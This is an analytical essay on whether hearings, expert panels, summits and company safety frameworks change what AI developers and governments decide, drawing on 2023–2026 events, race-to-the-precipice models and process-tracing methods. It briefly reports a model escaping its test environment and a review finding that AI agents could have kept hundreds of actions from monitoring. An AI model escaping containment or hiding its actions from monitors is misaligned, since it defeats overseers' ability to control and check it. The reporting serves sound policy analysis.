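# Whether institutional deliberation about AI risk changes what developers and governments do

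## What the question is, and who deliberates and decides

AI risk became a regular subject of official discussion in 2023. Since then, legislatures have held hearings on it, governments have met at summits, panels of scientists have written reports, and the companies that build the most capable systems have signed pledges and published safety policies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use (such as scams, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons), malfunctions (including the loss of human control over a system) and systemic effects (such as disruption of the labour market). It also explains that policymakers find the subject awkward because evidence of harm comes in more slowly than the systems improve. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave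 people exposed.

Some people credit institutional deliberation about AI risk with laws, safeguards and pauses in development. Others hold that competition and short-term incentives would have produced the same decisions without it.

In the autumn of 2026, both company leaders and politicians called for slower AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that heads of leading AI companies wanted a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, and that some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposals to slow AI development. It also cited a September poll in which 64% of US adults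 thought AI was developing "too fast".

Development continued nonetheless. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Hindi daily Amar Ujala, counts 12 models that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta launched between 7 October and 18 November, bringing their total for the year to 44. That count mixes flagship systems with light, cheap ones, so it is a poor measure of how fast AI is advancing. But flagship models also advanced. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable model for complex professional work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's assessment that this was the first model it had released externally at its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The same month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of an independent capability index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits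 Cyber Model*.

Yet Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and scrapped the previous Astra update less than two months earlier. People can therefore cite OpenAI's conduct in September as evidence that deliberation works, or its conduct in November as evidence that it changes nothing.

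### The September poll

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published the poll results for the AP-NORC Center on 8 October. The pollsters questioned 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, according to the Turkish daily Cumhuriyet's *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor*. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans said "too fast" (76% and 54%).

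Respondents' support for slowing AI had limits. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so of protecting workers. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and 45% of competing with China. Respondents had little faith in the people who would have to act, with 67% disapproving of President Trump's handling of AI and 39% trusting neither party on it.

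Most Americans already held this kind of opinion before the best-known incidents of 2026. In February of that year, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63%, or 75% if the 16% who answered "not sure" are excluded. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 voters a different question for a think tank that favours a cautious approach, and 72% preferred to slow AI development down, as Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported. The wordings and samples differ too much to show a trend, but they give no sign that the public turned against fast development in the summer of 2026. A majority that already existed cannot by itself explain why a company paused training in one month and resumed it in another.

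### Deliberation and decision

Deliberation here means weighing reasons about AI risk in an organised way before a decision, in hearings, panels, summits, consultations, reports or a company's own review bodies. A decision is an act that can be dated and attributed to a person or institution, such as passing a law, starting a training run, releasing a model or licensing an export.

Under these definitions, a poll is not deliberation, because respondents answer separately and nobody has to reconcile their answers. A chief executive's interview is not deliberation either, though it may prompt a hearing that is. "The industry sped up" is not a decision, because nobody made it on a particular day.

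Inaction is harder to classify as a decision. When a bill dies without a vote, it is sometimes possible to identify who declined to schedule one, and that refusal counts as a decision. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had to press congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026. But bills often fade without an identifiable refusal, which leaves less to test.

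The quantity of deliberation is a poor measure of its influence. Judged by meetings and pages, the US Senate's bipartisan working group on AI would rank near the top. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, formed the group in 2023, and it convened technology leaders from across the country. In 2024 it recommended that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards. Yet in November 2026 Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat who wants a new committee on AI, told AP, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

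The amount of deliberation can be a misleading measure of its influence. A serious incident may lead a committee to call witnesses and a company to stop a training run in the same week, and the hearing then looks like the cause of the pause although the incident led to both. Long discussion can also be a symptom of deadlock. And a few executives may decide whether to release a model in a short meeting that leaves no public record.

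### Where people deliberate

In a legislative hearing, committee members question witnesses to prepare a bill or oversee an agency. They can embarrass a witness and compel documents, but they cannot revoke an export licence or halt a training run. When the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, on 3 December 2026, its members could change the rules on chip sales only by persuading the rest of Congress or the administration.

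Expert panels have even less formal power. The largest such effort, the *International AI Safety Report*, had more than 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Outside specialists read early drafts, then the advisory panel, senior researchers, civil society groups and companies reviewed a consolidated version. Industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Yoshua Bengio, the chair, had final responsibility. Bengio and colleagues state that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. This protects its standing with governments that disagree, but means nobody can check whether a government followed its advice.

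International summits bring ministers and company heads together for a few days and usually end in a declaration without legal force. One result of the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, was the mandate for that same expert report. The mandate was an effect of the summit, but it set up more deliberation and was not yet a decision about AI.

In a public consultation, an agency or legislature publishes a draft or a set of questions and invites written comments before it finalizes the text. Companies, advocacy groups and individuals can all reply. Comparing the draft with the final version can show whether the text changed, but it does not always show who caused the change.

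Company boards and safety committees are closest to the decisions on training and release, but outsiders see the least of their work. A 2026 review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, gives a partial view. It found several weaknesses, one of which could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

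### Who holds the power to decide

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. The American companies usually named are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In the United States, the developer decides whether to train a model, when to release it and whether to delay. In September 2026, a federal power to block unsafe models existed only in a draft Senate bill, which would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The proposals under negotiation would also have let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). By 4 December, legislators had reached no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, AP reported.

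Developers bind themselves to some extent. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and on what it does if those safeguards are missing. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Frameworks usually follow "if-then" logic, so if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, certain protections must be in place. A model that reaches such a capability threshold can therefore still be released. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet, and put the model on sale. The company had also written the thresholds and chosen the safeguards.

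A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to a government or summit, with no legal penalty for breaking it. One example is the accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026, which relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. A framework, by contrast, is the company's own policy, which it can usually rewrite by itself. Either can become law, and Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of these practices.

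Power over legislation is more scattered. In Congress, committee chairs and party leaders control what comes to a vote, both chambers must agree, and the president can veto. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. That is enough to set the agenda, but not to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to end debate in the Senate, or the two-thirds in each chamber (290 and 67, with all members voting) needed to override a veto. State legislatures and governors can make their own laws, except where federal law displaces them. In the European Union, the Parliament and the member governments pass laws jointly.

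Congress appropriates public funding, so the working group's $32 billion proposal was advice to colleagues. Private funding, which pays for frontier training, depends on the companies' boards and investors. The Commerce Department, which answers to the president, issues export licences for advanced chips.

The person with formal power over a decision may not be the one who settles it. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026, and on 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had reinstated him, after the president and vice president pressed the directors, as Lau and colleagues describe. This decision was about a job, not AI risk, but anyone who looked only at the board's own reasons would have misread it.

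### The main episodes, 2023 to 2026

The dates below for OpenAI's pauses and releases come from Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*; Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*; The Straits Times; and Bloomberg. The dates of the chip decision, the midterms and the December hearing come from Lau and colleagues, and the dates of the first three summits come from Bengio and colleagues.

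| Date | Episode |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven US companies make voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI oversight |
| November 2023 | Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park |
| May 2024 | The Senate working group publishes its recommendations |
| May 2024 | Governments and companies meet at the Seoul summit |
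| August 2024 | The European Union's AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety |
| January 2025 | President Trump rescinds the 2023 executive order |
| February 2025 | Governments and companies meet at the Paris summit |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, a law on frontier AI transparency |
| December 2025 | The Trump administration agrees to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers |
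| February 2026 | The second *International AI Safety Report* appears; India hosts the next summit |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI discloses a pause in frontier training after a model escaped its test environment |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI begins a phased release of GPT-6 Astra |
| September 2026 | Senators negotiate a bill with a duty of care for AI developers |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models again and holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
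| September 2026 | Six technology executives sign a voluntary accord with President Trump |
| 1 October 2026 | OpenAI resumes training |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 3 December 2026 | The Senate Banking Committee questions Nvidia's chief executive |

### What kind of answer is possible

Deliberation changed a decision if the same people would have decided differently without it. Nobody can directly observe what they would have decided, and the evidence for it varies a lot from case to case. Export licences leave records, and the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published a set of them in November 2026. Legislatures leave drafts, amendments and votes. The public mostly learns a company's reasons for holding back a model from the company itself.

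It therefore makes sense to judge each decision separately. OpenAI's decisions to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, resume training on 1 October and release GPT-6.2 Astra need separate verdicts, even though the company made all three within about two months. Influence can also be partial. A hearing may change one clause of a law without affecting whether it passes, or delay a release that was coming anyway. In some cases, the available record will not be enough to distinguish between the explanations. There is no agreed scale for combining the verdicts into one score, which would require deciding how many delayed releases equal one chip licence.

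## The rival explanations and what each predicts

Suppose an expert panel recommends that developers test their models for help with biological weapons, and a year later a law requires such tests. At least four explanations fit those facts. The legislators may have read the panel's reasons and acted on them. The panel may have changed what legislators saw as a problem, and that change in opinion led to the law. The legislators may have already wanted the law and cited the panel to justify it. Or the developers may have already been running the tests for commercial reasons, and accepted a law that required nothing new of them. The panel made a difference in the first two cases but changed very little in the last two.

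### Reasons that change a decision

Attempts to tell these accounts apart usually start with the work of Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who studied how governments use research. The literature that grew from her work distinguishes three uses. In instrumental use, officials act directly on a finding to solve a specific problem. In conceptual use, the research changes how they understand a subject. In symbolic use, they cite research to justify a position they hold for other reasons, or use ongoing research as an excuse for doing nothing. The distinction also applies easily to hearings, summits and company safety reviews.

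When people say that a report "led to" a law, they usually mean instrumental use. If it happened, the decision should differ from what the decision-maker had planned, come soon after the deliberation, and go in a direction that participants argued for. Somebody should also give something up, as when a company loses revenue by delaying a launch because its safety committee found a flaw. The change should last after press coverage ends, because the reason for it still holds.

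Timing is the weakest of these signs because by 2026 almost any decision about AI came after some hearing or report. Specific content, such as a definition or deadline that appears in testimony before it appears in a bill, is better evidence.

### Ideas that change slowly

Weiss doubted that instrumental use was the norm. In her 1977 article *Research for Policy's Sake*, she wrote that officials use research mostly "to orient themselves to problems". Carrie Conaway thinks this conceptual use is probably far more common than direct use. If so, looking only for recommendations that became law will miss most of deliberation's influence.

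The explanation is hard to test because it can fit almost any evidence. Given a long enough delay, people can credit any decision to a changed climate of opinion, and no short-run failure counts against it. Testing it requires naming the idea, showing that the decision-makers did not already hold it, and finding how it reached them. The "if-then" logic of safety frameworks is distinctive enough to trace this way, but "concern about AI" is not, since people could have picked it up from incidents, products or each other.

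### Symbolic use and decoupling

Officials can use deliberation symbolically without much cynicism. A minister who has already decided to fund chip factories may cite a summit declaration in support. A legislature under pressure may set up a working group and point to it whenever someone demands a law.

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations need outside support and win it partly by having the offices, policies and procedures that people expect. These structures often fit badly with the daily work. Following them strictly would make the work less efficient, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. So organisations keep the structures but don't make the daily work conform to them, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. In their examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates and schools play down measures of achievement.

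The equivalent at an AI company would be a safety board with a charter and a staff but no effect on release dates. If Meyer and Rowan are right, developers' published policies should resemble one another more than their practices do, and companies should resist outside inspection more than they resist publishing policies. The gap between policy and practice should be widest where outsiders have the most trouble checking results. Meyer and Rowan note that car makers have limited room for decoupling because customers and governments can inspect each car. Outsiders can likewise see whether a model writes good code, but they cannot easily see how much a company has reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

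Meyer and Rowan do not regard all this as fraud, however. People who publicly commit to a policy often also commit to making things work behind the scenes, so a promise that began as display can come to have some effect on what they do.

Nils Brunsson, who studied Swedish local governments, adds that talk can take the place of action. Organisations face contradictory demands, and Brunsson (1986) observes in *Organizing for Inconsistencies* that they can satisfy one group with what they say, another with what they decide and a third with what they do. Before an election, the leading politicians of one Swedish city ranked 44 possible investments, put a new school at the top and campaigned on it. A few weeks after the election they ranked the school next to last, and a month later the budget left it out. The following year the city carried out only one of the projects in the budget, a new town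 hall.

The budget was a formal decision, but most of its projects went unbuilt. A law or a company policy can be symbolic in the same way, so evidence that deliberation produced one is not enough without evidence of what people did afterwards.

Brunsson also expects open disagreement and little action when politicians decide first and ask administrators to carry out the decision. He expects agreement followed by action when administrators have already acted, or want to, and ask the politicians to approve. A harmonious hearing is therefore less impressive on his account, because a committee that quickly agrees may be approving something that others settled earlier.

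*Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency* introduces the term "reverse coupling" for a more troubling version, in which actions counteract ambitious talk and so compensate for it. Brunsson had noticed something similar in Sweden, where a liberal government that took power after 44 years of socialist rule nationalized more of industry than any other government. An AI company might likewise find it easier to speed up development after a well-received safety pledge. That would count as influence, because the company would have acted differently without the pledge, but few supporters of deliberation would want this result.

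### Competition

According to the competition explanation, rivalry determines what developers and governments do, and what anyone says about risk makes no difference. One version of this argument is that a lab that slows down may lose its commercial lead to a rival. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, traces this version partly to Anthropic's chief executive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the same logic to governments, whose officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

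*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this idea. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

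Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival's win. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own choice.

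Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. The leader's safety follows from what it takes to deter the rival:

1. If the leader holds safety s, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, which is also the rival's expected payoff.
2. If the rival lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the rival's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
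3. The rival therefore has no reason to undercut as long as s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.
4. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, and safety cannot exceed 1. So it chooses s = min(1, D/e), the smaller of the two numbers.

With a lead of D = 0.2 and enmity of e = 0.5, the leader holds s = 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can hold s = 0.8, and the risk drops to 20%. Nobody has become more skilled or more worried about disaster. The rival simply has less reason to gamble, so the leader can afford more care. Once the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader takes every precaution. (Armstrong and colleagues argue for this result from what deters the runner-up, and do not prove that it is the only equilibrium.)

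#### Adding a legal minimum

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a minimum safety rule, so the following extension is my own. Suppose a regulator requires both teams to keep s at 0.7 or above, and the lead is still 0.2. If ties go to the leader, the rival cannot overtake a leader whose safety is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 or less. The leader can therefore keep s at 0.9, and the risk is 10%.

The leader can go no higher than 0.9 at either level of enmity. If it chose 0.95, the rival could win with a safety just under 0.75, for a payoff of about 0.75. Letting the leader win would give the rival 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 at the higher enmity and about 0.71 at the lower one, so the rival would undercut in both cases. The leader still ends up well above the legal minimum because it no longer has to fear a rival that cuts further.

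But the rule has to bind the rival too. Suppose it binds only the leader, enmity is 0.5, and the leader keeps its safety level at exactly 0.7. Because the leader obeys the rule, the rival wins with a safety level just under 0.5. The risk is then about 50%, barely lower than with no rule.

#### When information makes things worse

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can be more dangerous when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams at maximum enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, there is no risk if no team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know everything. A leader that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead, but teams that know nothing can't tell whether a rival is close.

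The ranking can change when enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage. It can then be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own, although complete ignorance remains safest. Even so, the result suggests that transparency can increase risk. A hearing that reveals how close the second-placed company is could make the first one less careful.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, including in response to each other. If a firm can hide its progress until deployment, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. The results probably differ mainly because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once and cannot respond to a rival. Real developers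 constantly revise their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to a pacing agreement that has to last.

#### What talk can change

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, talk matters only if it changes something that affects the race, such as enmity between teams, the size of the lead, the information teams have or the rules that can be enforced. Merging teams or finding a technology for which recklessness brings less advantage would also help, but few hearings attempt either. A summit might reduce enmity by building trust, and an export control might lengthen a lead. A declaration in which every company affirms that it takes safety seriously does nothing by itself, because every team in the model would already prefer to be safe.

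This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that every team knows exactly how dangerous a given level of safety is. Real developers disagree about that, sometimes within the same company, and an expert report or an internal review may persuade one of them that it has underestimated the danger. The model therefore shows only that reasons are not enough when everyone already agrees about the risk and the race continues anyway.

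### Where the race model may fail

Several AI companies earn money at once, and coming second still has value. Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption that only one firm can win. In their model, both firms earn profits until a disaster ends profits for both, and the risk of disaster grows as capabilities move ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium of the main kind they study, but the leader pausing to let safety research catch up still is. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are stable. Talk might matter most in this middle range, because the firms may need a way to settle on the same outcome.

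*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the prospect of an enormous disaster deters nobody, because in its model the loss enters every competitor's payoff identically and cancels out of the decision to wait or deploy. But a loss cancels out only if a firm expects it equally whether it waits or not. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reduce the danger by pausing, so the loss does not cancel out for that firm. A company far ahead of the field resembles that leader more than one of several companies at the same level does, since a company in a close group may reasonably think that its own pause would change little.

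Some safety work makes a product better, which counts against the race model's assumption that safety always slows developers down. Customers do not want an AI agent that deletes their files, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should produce considerable investment against many types of accident. It also argues that frontier companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, which seems the right reply on behalf of the race model. Companies will adopt profitable safety measures without a summit, so the disputed cases are the precautions that customers never notice.

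Labs can also choose safety and speed separately. In Gan's model, three labs choose what share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. The race lasts 18 months if they compete and 69 months if a common rule governs that share. If the chance of catastrophe in the race is 75%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. Requiring every lab to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting speed, reduces it only to about 54%. The 0.7 minimum described above worked so well because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that must be safer must also be slower. Gan's figures are illustrative and start from an assumed scenario, so the percentages deserve little weight, but the comparison still helps explain why a rule about audits may leave the race unchanged. Gan draws that conclusion about the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit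 on speed.

**No liability and no customer demand.** *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general objection that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all stop competition from reducing safety. I extend the race model again to include liability, so that a winner that causes a disaster pays a penalty of 0.5, half the value of success. With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader can now keep its safety level at 0.8 instead of 0.4, because undercutting is a worse gamble for the rival.

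That is a large effect, but it assumes that courts can trace the harm and that the company can still pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. After the largest disasters, there might be no solvent company left to sue. Liability and customer demand therefore weaken the competition explanation more for everyday failures than for catastrophes.

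**People behave as the model requires.** Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested something close to this with 338 participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of players chose between safe development, which moved them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

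The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no safer than those facing 60%, and a player's general taste for risk did not predict unsafe choices. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to matter, although that result was less stable. This gives the competition explanation some support, since people reacted to their rival. But only the player who took the risk was exposed to it, so the experiment did not test how people treat a disaster they would share.

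### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations can all be true at once. Competition may determine how fast a company trains its models, while symbolic use may explain why it publishes a pledge about that pace. A hearing held only for show may still introduce an idea that legislators act on three years later.

Some evidence is also less decisive than it looks. A costly pause does not by itself refute the competition explanation, because in the race model a developer with a comfortable lead can choose full safety without any deliberation. Competition is much harder to accept as the explanation when a rival is close behind, unless the rival also has to stop. Strict terms in a law do not rule out symbolic use either, and Brunsson's town hall is a reason to wait for the spending before judging. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause of a decision.

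| Explanation | Timing | Content | Cost borne | Once attention fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons change the decision | The decision soon follows the deliberation and departs from an earlier plan | Specific terms that participants argued for | The decision-maker gives up money, time or power | Practice continues until someone finds a better reason to change it |
| Ideas change slowly | The decision may come years later, in another institution | A new problem or concept, with details that differ from the original advice | Low at first, then higher as more people accept the idea | The idea returns in later bills and policies |
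| Deliberation is symbolic | The deliberation follows a private decision, or peaks with public pressure | Broad aims, or terms that match existing plans | Little beyond staff time and publicity | Practice drifts away from policy, and the organisation resists inspection |
| Competition decides | The decision follows rivals' moves, whatever the calendar of hearings | Terms that developers already meet, or exceptions in case rivals do not comply | Substantial only if rivals pay too, the lead is safe or customers reward it | Restraint ends when a rival catches up, unless an enforced rule binds both |

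## How to test whether deliberation changed a particular decision

Several of these explanations will often fit the same pause or law. To choose between them, an investigator has to find evidence in the record that we would expect if one explanation were true but not if the others were. Political scientists call this process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, selected and analysed in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. The method suits decisions about AI because each happens only once, so nobody can observe what would have happened in September 2026 without the hearings.

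### The procedure

1. Name one decision, its date and the people who made it, such as OpenAI's choice to resume training on 1 October 2026.
2. State the counterfactual, meaning what those people would have decided without the deliberation. The best basis for it is a plan that existed beforehand, such as a launch schedule, a budget or the first draft of a bill.
3. List the rival causes. For AI decisions the usual ones are an incident, a rival's move, lobbying, an election and cost.
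4. Write down which traces each cause should have left, before looking for any of them.
5. Collect the record, and note the places that turned up nothing.
6. Weigh each piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be under one explanation than under another.
7. Give a verdict and a level of confidence. "The hearing probably changed the reporting deadline, but not whether the bill passed" is a useful verdict, and so is "the record cannot separate these two causes".

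The fourth step, working out what evidence each possible cause would have left, takes the most thought. If an incident caused a training pause, there should be an incident report from before the pause, and the company should have spent the pause fixing the flaw it described. If a rival's move caused a release, internal messages should mention the rival, and the release date should have shifted after the rival's announcement. Lobbying leaves meeting logs and sometimes a clause that matches a lobbyist's draft. If an election mattered, legislators in close races should have changed their positions more than those with safe seats. If cost mattered, it should show up in budgets and chip orders, and it should also have delayed projects that nobody considered dangerous. If deliberation mattered, somebody must have carried an argument from the hearing or panel to the person who decided, and that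 person should have acted differently afterwards.

Each alternative to the claim that deliberation changed a decision needs its own description, because the same clue can be strong evidence against one alternative and weak evidence against another. "The deliberation made no difference" is too vague to serve as the rival explanation. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, illustrate this with a murder case in which the police find suspect A's glove at the scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger to A, but weak evidence if the only other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it.

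### Which records deserve the most weight

The table ranks sources by how much they usually reveal about why somebody made a decision. Records from the time of the decision rank above later recollections, and private records rank above public ones.

| Source | Why it ranks here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the deciding meeting | Somebody wrote down the options and arguments at the time | The writer may omit the argument that settled the matter |
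| Emails and court exhibits | The authors were usually writing to colleagues, not to the public | Each side in a lawsuit picks the exhibits that help its case |
| Drafts and redlines (versions with the changes marked) | They show exactly which words changed, and when | They rarely show who wanted the change or why |
| Sworn testimony | A witness who lies risks prosecution | Witnesses prepare, and nobody can easily disprove a claim about motives |
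| Interviews | The interviewer can ask what would have happened otherwise | People forget, and they protect their reputations |
| Public statements | They are easy to find and date | Their authors want to persuade somebody |

This order is a rule of thumb and changes with the question. For example, a redline is better than any set of minutes for checking whether a clause changed after a consultation.

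Fairfield and Charman also warn against giving a source one fixed grade for reliability. In their example, a president's adviser tells a researcher that Congress agreed to negotiate over pensions after the president appealed to the public. The adviser has little reason to distort the story if the appeal did win over Congress, but a strong reason to tell the same story if the president's chief of staff bribed the legislators. They therefore treat the evidence as the fact that the adviser said this, without assuming it is true, and ask how likely the adviser would be to say it in each case. The same method applies to an executive who credits a safety board with delaying a launch.

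A second source may also add less evidence than it seems to. If a newspaper printed the same story months before the adviser told it in an interview, the adviser may have read it there.

### Four tests and what they are worth

Collier describes four tests, adapted from work by the political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett, and illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer.

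A straw in the wind is evidence that makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. Straker had a bill in his pocket for an expensive dress his wife knew nothing about, which is weak evidence of money trouble. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain possible. A suspect named Simpson was carrying a possible murder weapon, so Holmes cannot rule him out, but that alone does not prove he is guilty.

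Finding a smoking gun strongly supports an explanation, while failing to find one weakens it only slightly. For example, somebody drugged the stable boy, and the maid had brought his curried mutton to the stable, so the plan must have begun in Straker's household. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. Collier notes that a single test rarely achieves this in social science, though several tests together may. BetterEvaluation, an online guide for evaluators, also warns that such evidence is rarely available.

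All four tests come down to two probabilities: the chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is true, and the chance of finding it if a rival explanation is true. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then says how far to change one's mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The table uses invented numbers to show how the tests differ. In every row, the investigator starts with a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4) that deliberation changed the decision.

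| Test | Chance of the evidence if deliberation mattered | Chance if it did not | Probability if the evidence turns up | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 27% | 14% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 32% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 83% | 17% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 96% | 1% |

Timing is the most familiar hoop test, since a hearing cannot have caused a decision that everyone involved had already made and never revisited.

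Fairfield and Charman would drop the names of the tests, because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. Collier partly agrees and warns against treating the distinctions as rigid. For example, whether the knife that Holmes finds with Straker is a smoking gun or a straw in the wind depends on whether the investigator thinks it extraordinarily odd or only a little unusual. The names are still convenient if the investigator can say roughly which probabilities they stand for.

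A more serious objection is that the probabilities are guesses. Fairfield and Charman, who applied this method to Chile's 2005 tax reform, admit that assigning numbers to this kind of evidence involves a good deal of arbitrariness. One reply, which Bennett (2022) credits to the political scientist Macartan Humphreys in *A Seminal Achievement*, is that Bayesian analysis makes visible the judgements that researchers already had to make. Two people who disagree about a training pause can then find out whether they disagree about the starting probability or about what a particular email shows. That seems a good enough reason to write down numbers for the one or two most important pieces of evidence and use words for the rest.

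### A worked case: the 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training their strongest models. An open letter is closer to a petition than to deliberation, but this one is a good practice case because its request was specific.

#### The request

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune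 (2023) pointed out a week later. By then more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's website later showed 31,810 signatures.

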